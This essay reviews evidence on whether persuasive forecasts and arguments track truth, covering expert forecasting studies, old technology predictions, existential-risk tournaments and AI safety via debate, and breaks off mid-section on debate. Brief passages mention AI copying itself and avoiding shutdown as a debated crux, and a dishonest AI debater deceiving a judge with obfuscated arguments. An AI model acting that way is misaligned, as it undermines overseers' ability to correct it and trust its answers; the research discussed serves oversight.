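Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. There were 21 such questions in each year. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

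Based on participants' own accounts of their careers and publications, the researchers classified four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that changed | Always predicting no change | Predicting the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
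|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | .10 | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | .10 | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | .13 | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

The base rate is a demanding benchmark because it uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Even so, the proliferation experts' error score on 25-year forecasts was half that of the base rate. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the nuclear declarations that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts.

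Across all three periods, when experts put the chance of a nuclear declaration above 50%, it happened 77% of the time, compared with 55% for non-experts, so the experts were not simply raising more alarms. Expertise made no clear difference in forecasts about borders.

Accuracy also fell faster for borders, where Brier scores rose by about 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. The growing number of events does not explain the difference, since the base-rate benchmark worsened by the same 0.08 in both subjects between 5-year and 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer where experts start with an advantage. This may be because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally good theory of secession. But two subjects are too few to establish a general rule.

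The experts' success also depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries on the list that declared themselves nuclear powers. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate results, even though the same countries appear in all three periods. The experts' advantage is therefore less certain than the tests imply. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so the scores probably overstate how predictable world politics is in general.

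In 1997, the experts gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years, while non-experts gave it 13%. The experts scored better because no such war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007.

Someone reading these forecasts in 1997 could have checked whether each person's probabilities fitted together. If the risk stays constant and an event has probability f in one period, the chance that it happens at least once in n periods is

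1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A 10% risk over five years therefore becomes about 41% over 25. Most people who began at 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies. On nuclear weapons, experts followed the formula most closely, which fits the earlier finding that coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. With both subjects combined, however, expertise made no clear difference.

Tetlock and colleagues quote one explanation from 1997, whose writer worried about South Asia and North Korea, doubted that sanctions could overcome nationalism there, and expected Israel and the United States to make it hard for Middle Eastern countries to get a bomb. It reads very well in hindsight, but the researchers picked it after they knew the outcome, and nobody asked readers in 1997 whether they found it more convincing than rival explanations.

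Forecasting skill may fade more slowly than people often assume. Tetlock has written that experts' accuracy declined toward chance five years out, but Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed his data, found only a small drop. Experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes when they looked one or two years ahead, and about 13% when they looked further, mostly three to five years.

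### Four reviews of technology forecasts

Technology has a longer record, because people have published predictions about it for more than a century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examined a famous 1967 list of forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected predictions about warfare in 2020. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022, for Arb Research) scored the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The blogger Dan Luu reviewed the futurists on a Wikipedia list.

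| Review | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, listed in 1967 for the year 2000 | An average rating of "good" or better from eight judges | About 45% right |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements from the 1990s about 2020 | A working system anywhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | Average score of 76% |
| Leech | Predictions by three mid-century writers | Clearly right, as opposed to clearly wrong, ambiguous or a near miss | Neither great nor terrible |
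| Luu | Predictions by well-known futurists | True when read literally | 3%, 7% and 10% for the three futurists he could score |

Albright's list came from *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. Kahn's biographer called the book the most important work in futurology. The judges gave high marks to the predictions of business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

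Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that the innovations on their main list were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that they expected about that share to come true. He points out that they would have accepted odds equivalent to probabilities of up to 83% for a second list of "less likely" innovations, so those on the main list must have seemed likelier than that.

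If they had given every item a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score would have been

(0.9 − 0.45)² + 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Futurists admired the book, and its authors were confident, yet neither fact would have helped a reader in 1967 to judge these predictions. Admiration is only a loose proxy for persuasiveness, of course, and this is a single book.

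### Why the reviews disagree

Kott and Perconti judged forecasters by much more lenient rules. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 about warfare in 2020 and kept five sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They dropped statements that were too vague to check and reworded cautious ones, such as "technology X may be possible if research goes well", as definite predictions.

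Ten senior US Army scientists then judged the statements. The results were published in 2018, two years before the forecasts came due. A technology counted if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, even if it was not in general use. The judges could give half marks, and the researchers settled the judges' disagreements.

The final list contains contradictory forecasts. One source predicted that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft, and another that no such guns would be available on ground or air platforms. At least one was likely to earn credit whatever happened. A score of 76% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a simple rule, or an informed reader in the 1990s, would have scored on the same list.

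Timing matters even more. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A technology predicted in 1995 for 2020, for example, had to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Kott and Perconti would also have counted it if it had arrived in 2001.

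Each rule suits some purposes. An army that wants to know which weapons it may face can use a forecast that gets the technology right and the date wrong by ten years, but someone deciding whether to retrain for a new career because of AI needs an accurate date.

Luu's very low figures come from his strict scoring and his choice of futurists. He read predictions literally, counted near misses as wrong and left out claims that something "may" happen. The futurists he chose were famous, and bold predictions may have brought them more fame than careful ones would have.

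Luu's clearest example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. A business partner credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. Luu scored 59 predictions from the same list and found four right, or 7%. In Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers rated a different set of predictions, which Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009, and judged around 30% true. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

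Arb's reviewers graded the forecasts more generously than Luu did. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Arb on the project, explains on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted writers who had thought seriously about future technology but were not famous merely because they had been right, which is a sensible way to avoid selecting only successful forecasters. Luu objects that some predictions Arb marked as clearly right were not really predictions. One said that computers "may well" help people to be creative, which could hardly turn out false. Luu also complains that Karnofsky raised the writers' scores by leaving near misses out of the accuracy calculation.

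### Signs that a reader could have seen at the time

A forecast's subject was one useful clue to its accuracy. In Albright's review, about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. In Kott and Perconti's review, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored 87% on average, while those about physical technologies such as weapons and vehicles scored 65%. Albright suggests that computers were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

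Forecasters can also go badly wrong by extrapolating a trend. According to Luu, Kurzweil assumed that progress would accelerate in almost every field. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The futurist Patrick Dixon was roughly right about the falling cost of phone lines, but he misjudged how people would respond, expecting homes to have many lines by 2005.

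Dixon's mistake fits an older finding. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. That is a reason to be cautious about essays on AI in 2040, which often use a trend in computing to predict jobs, wars or the balance of power.

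In Wise's data, general technical expertise had at best a weak relationship with accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject had none. Luu, by contrast, thinks that successful predictors, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subjects in detail and learned from their mistakes, while unsuccessful ones applied a few big ideas to everything. This resembles Tetlock's distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. But Luu chose his successful predictors from memory, partly because he already knew they had done well, and acknowledges that this could have biased the comparison. He also knew the outcomes when he judged how well people had reasoned.

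A correct forecast can come from a bad argument. Dixon predicted that people serious about protecting their data would back it up online. His reason was that copying a hard disk would take thousands of floppy disks, but larger portable disks and tapes were already on sale. Anyone who knew this could have noticed the flaw in his argument, but would have been wrong to reject his forecast.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

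Many old predictions are too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Without a standard of reliability, no one can say when this came true. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. A person whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Muehlhauser adds that researchers rarely have a simple baseline for comparison, such as the continuation of a trend, so they can't tell whether the forecasts were difficult. Many forecasters also had little reason to aim for accuracy, since nobody planned to check their predictions.

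Even precisely worded forecasts can be scored oddly. Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the study by Fye and colleagues, and Open Philanthropy's notes on the follow-up describe a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But the scoring method treated the forecast as a prediction of when employment would reach 55.2%. That happened in 1985, slightly too early to count, so the forecast was counted as a failure.

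Hindsight also biases scoring, because scorers usually know what happened. A vague sentence about machines that share information looks much more like a prediction of the internet to someone who uses the internet every day. Scorers could reduce this bias by agreeing on what each forecast means before looking up the outcome, but they couldn't eliminate it, because they would still remember the past 30 years.

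Famous forecasts are a poor sample for judging how accurate forecasters have been. In 2014, newspapers praised Isaac Asimov for the predictions he made in 1964 about life 50 years later, but few journalists looked for forgotten writers whose equally plausible predictions from that year were wrong. People also remember some spectacular failures, so it isn't clear whether the surviving record makes forecasters look better or worse than they were.

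### The bet between Ehrlich and Simon

One of the most famous failures is *The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologist Paul Ehrlich. The book opens with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. It became a bestseller and made Ehrlich a celebrity. Luu reports that when famine on that scale did not come, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". He later denied having made any predictions.

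The economist Julian Simon, who was much less well known, argued that people respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he offered a bet on the price of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay him if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, but the metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

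Ehrlich, whose argument was the more celebrated, lost the bet partly through bad luck. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski examined other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that he would have won in more than half of them. Metal prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, and 1980 was a good year to bet that they would fall.

Ehrlich's failed famine forecast is better evidence against his argument than the bet he lost to Simon, because famine was the disaster he was warning about. But the bet makes a better story, and Simon's admirers have used it ever since to argue that resources won't run out. Ehrlich could have won if the bet had started in a different year, and his admirers could then have used it to support his argument.

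### How many forecasts would a direct test need?

To find out whether persuasive long-range forecasts come true more often, researchers would have to measure how far each argument moved its readers, then wait for the outcomes. The number of forecasts they would need depends on how strong the link is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of r at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

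n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3

independent forecasts. Artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which is almost equal to r when r is small. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of success.

| Correlation | Comparable result from short-range forecasts | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| .19 | AI-scored reasoning in ACE, or readers' ratings in the 2025 study | About 215 |
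| .10 | None; a value in between | About 780 |
| .07 | Readers' ratings in ACE | About 1,600 |

The link may well be weaker over 25 years, since chance events have more time to affect the outcome, and a weaker link would take more forecasts to detect. The existing collections are too small to reliably detect even the strongest of these correlations. Tetlock and colleagues had 82 questions with a 25-year deadline. Even if those had been independent and had come with persuasiveness scores, a study of them would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting a correlation of .19.

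Independence is the harder requirement to meet, because forecasts on one subject, such as AI in 2040, tend to be right or wrong together. If every 20 forecasts on a subject contained only as much information as four independent ones, researchers would need more than 1,000 forecasts on over 50 subjects to detect a correlation of .19, and about 8,000 forecasts on 400 subjects to detect a correlation of .07.

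The cleanest approach would be to record readers' beliefs before and after they read forecasts published today, and to score those forecasts in the 2040s. Researchers can't easily get results sooner by showing old essays to new readers, because hindsight affects how readers judge the arguments. Someone who reads a 1988 argument that the Soviet Union would last for decades already knows that it collapsed in 1991, and will find the argument less convincing.

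## Do forecasters who argue with each other get closer to the truth?

Forecasters who work in teams tend to do somewhat better on questions that resolve within months. Much of the benefit comes from averaging their forecasts, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Two studies recorded well-informed people's beliefs about risks through 2100 before and after months of argument, and most of the disagreement remained in both.

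### Averaging and arguing

Suppose three teammates give an event a 20%, 40% and 60% chance, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, or about 0.19 on average, while their average forecast of 40% scores 0.16. This advantage doesn't depend on the outcome, because for any group

average score of the members = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

So unless everyone already agrees, the average forecast always beats the average member.

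Ferreiro, Deroy and Bahrami (2023), in *Compromising improves forecasting*, measured the benefit of compromise in ACE, using 382 yes-or-no questions and 3,067 people in 88 teams. A team's average forecast had a smaller error than its members' forecasts in every period they examined, starting about 100 days before the deadline. They then shuffled people into artificial teams whose members had not worked together, and averaging still helped. They concluded that the benefit of compromise does not depend on discussion. This doesn't show that discussion is useless, since everyone in the data had already talked with their real teammates.

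Arguing improves a team's average forecast only if it moves that average toward the truth. If one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%, and they persuade each other to move to 40%, their individual scores improve on average, but the team's average forecast is still 40%.

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues analysed 982 ACE forecasters in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (2018). The organisers had randomly assigned some to work alone and others to teams of 12 to 15. Team members discussed the questions online, but each entered their own forecast and got their own score, so any advantage from teamwork did not come from averaging forecasts. Ordinary teams did only slightly better than people working alone.

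Teams of top forecasters did much better, and talent was only part of the reason. Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had barely qualified for a top team with people who had barely missed out, so the two groups were about equally skilled. Those invited to join scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher the following year. They also received training, so the gain can't all be attributed to argument. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of better analysis from that of the extra information good teammates supply.

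Ferreiro and colleagues cite an estimate that when competing forecasters can talk, about half of the gain in accuracy comes from reducing random error, a quarter from better information and a quarter from reducing bias. Information improves when someone mentions a fact that a teammate had missed and can then look up. Forecasters discussing the year 2100 have fewer facts of that kind to share.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

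The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. It asked 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with deadlines from 2024 to 2100. The organisers said in their call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they wanted explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction.

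The forecasting had four stages. People first made their forecasts in private, then discussed and revised them in teams, which wrote up their main arguments. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. The organisers also paid for accuracy. For questions that would not resolve for decades, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

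The largest disagreement was about AI. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the final median forecasts below. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
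| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap on extinction by 2100 had been wider at the start. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the study, gives the original medians as 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The difference therefore fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

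Even that may have had little to do with argument. Both medians fell instead of moving toward each other. Karger says that news about growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts, and he doesn't put much weight on the result. Across the whole tournament, he calls persuasion "largely a wash". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper, reports that neither side materially moved the other.

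Some of the exchanges were poor. Karger describes experts who based a forecast on the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The discussion ended there. Other exchanges went better, usually because one person pointed out a key fact that the other had forgotten, and the other then revised the forecast.

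Participants posted complaints under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waited so long for feedback that they no longer remembered the details well. The same person found other people's notes hastily written and never got to know their teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated subjects and wanted calls. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

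A side experiment suggests that the way researchers ask about tiny probabilities can change forecasts far more than months of argument. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. They then showed the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities. The median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and would probably shift less, but nobody knows by how much. The difference between 0.38% and 3% may partly reflect how people turn "very unlikely" into a number.

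### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

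The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. After four months of argument, people's forecasts were still far apart on many questions, and the averaging formula shows why that variety was useful.

Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The three tests are MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

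| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. Each of the four results favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improved in the same few years, so it would be a mistake to multiply the ratios, which would give about 65.

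The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. These were different experts from the ones on AI, but both groups expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did, which made their errors smaller than the superforecasters' on AI and larger on climate.

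The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range estimates to trust, but so far the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 have all been close to zero. This is a weak test, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and people who disagreed about extinction had often made similar short-range forecasts. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve when you can see only the beginning.

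AI progress has since diverged further from both groups' expectations. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027.

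The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The organisers class these forecasts, which look about eight years ahead, as medium-run. The results may show whether people who are accurate at that range hold different views on the risks by 2100 from those of less accurate forecasters. Evidence on longer-run accuracy will not be available until 2050.

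### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

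The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and held video calls in pairs every two weeks, mostly with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history, and questioned AI risk experts from outside the study.

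The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of this movement came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one clearly cited a point about the evidence, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, and a tenth corrected a typing error.

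Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. The worried group knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone on Earth would be very hard, and the sceptics knew why the worried group thought AI would be hard to control. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can list an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

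The two sides also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

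This is partly because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% should therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, and at most a 0.4% chance of reaching 25%. If sceptics had expected the evidence by 2030 to make them much more worried, they would already have been more worried.

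The remaining disagreement was largely about timing. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

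The two groups' dates reflected different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and said that a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more.

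The conjunction rule didn't help settle this, because each side could apply it to the other. Sceptics said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while the worried group said many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both descriptions can be accurate, and which one sounds like a long chain of unlikely steps depends on the listener's starting assumptions.

### Why so few people changed their minds

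*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people must hold the same beliefs if they start with the same prior probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge among them. The paper notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful.

People with different priors can accept the same argument and remain as far apart as before. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% hear an argument for concern, and both give it a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The sceptic should move to 0.15% and the expert to 33%, which widens the gap between them by eight points even though they agree on the argument's strength. Moving the sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take a likelihood ratio of 333, or about 15 independent arguments of that strength.

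This account fits much of the evidence. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI in the 2022 tournament also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates partly reflected a general view of how fragile the world is. But the account doesn't explain where the priors came from or whether they were any good.

A more flattering explanation is that both sides were right to resist arguments they could not check. Readers of forecasting rationales do only slightly better than chance at picking the accurate ones, so a person who moved from 0.1% to 10% after a good debate would be overreacting. But if arguments about 2100 are that unreliable, people should also doubt the arguments behind their own forecasts and give weight to the fact that equally careful people disagree. Doing so would have brought the two groups' forecasts closer together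 even if nobody had found the other side convincing, yet the gap mostly remained.

In the published paper, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate does look like a bias, but the pattern in their forecasts is ambiguous, because someone who sincerely expects slow progress followed by very rapid progress would make the same forecasts.

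The arguments may also have been bad or badly delivered. This is plausible for the 2022 tournament, which had anonymous comment threads and a high dropout rate. It is less plausible for the 2023 study, although a study of 22 people over eight weeks can't rule it out. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 hours did not.

New evidence may help more than further discussion. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), scholars looked back on projects they had done with academic opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory holds, but opponents who disagree about the year 2100 can't run that kind of study.

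Different priors seem to be the strongest explanation, since they account for why people could understand each other, agree about the next few years and still not converge. Confirmation bias may well have contributed, but neither study can show how much.

### Holding out is not a sign of being right

The case for AI risk failed to move capable sceptics who had studied it for 80 hours, and the sceptics' case failed to bring the worried group anywhere near 0.1%. Because both groups held out, the sceptics' resistance doesn't show that the case for AI risk is weak. The stalemate does show that neither side had an argument like the one about Linda, which convinces nearly everyone who follows it.

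An argument's persuasiveness also depends on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard University event on the subject. Among people who knew little about it beforehand, 60% became more worried and none became less worried. The self-described experts who changed their minds all became less worried. The actual risk was the same for both groups, so neither group's reaction is a reliable measure of it.

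The participants were not random samples of informed opinion either. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. People who were even more worried than the experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, because both groups' estimates could be too high or both too low.

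Even the outcome may not show which side was closer to the truth. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. For the 2023 study's forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, the ratio would be 1.25, so a reader who had thought the two sides equally credible would then favour the sceptics by 56% to 44%.

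Agreement would not have shown that the participants had found the truth, either. If the superforecasters had persuaded the experts to adopt their views on AI progress in 2022, the tournament would have looked like a success for debate, but the experts' forecasts for all four AI results would have been worse.

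## Do judges find the truth by hearing both sides?

In experiments, judges who hear two AI systems argue for opposing answers generally answer more accurately than judges who hear one system argue for one answer. The advantage is clearest when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't read, and less certain when they argue about general facts. These debaters only have to convince a third party, usually about a question whose answer the researchers already know, whereas the sceptics and worried experts of 2023 had to convince each other, and mostly failed.

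### How AI safety via debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for questions on which people can't check an AI system's answer themselves but may be able to follow an objection to it. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

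Suppose two systems are debating where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge learns about the passport problem and its solution without reading everything about either place.

The method relies on the premise that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. The premise is a demanding version of the idea that persuasiveness tracks truth, because it has to hold when both sides are skilled and want to win. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds.

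In theory, a short debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to check. Suppose a system claims there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether one number is prime, but not a million of them. The system has to say how many of the 80,000 lie in each half of the range. At least one of those two figures must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. The system then has to split that half the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge can test it. An opponent can't catch a system that gives the right figures. More generally, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations could answer any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes perfect play in many board games.

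This procedure fails if the opponent can't tell which half contains the error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument, where the opponent can only guess which step is false.

Irving and colleagues first tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters, one of them lying, each named a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. Having only two digits to choose between made the judge's task easier, although the researchers let the liar use whichever wrong digit worked best. The debaters could choose their evidence but couldn't fake it, as in the most successful experiments with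 people.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this comparison and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

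### From no benefit to a large one

The first experiments with people found no benefit from hearing both sides. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave judges 90 seconds to answer a question about a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, which is too little time to read it. One group had only the story, a second also saw short quotations that hired writers had picked to support each of two answers, and a third saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotations but not the arguments.

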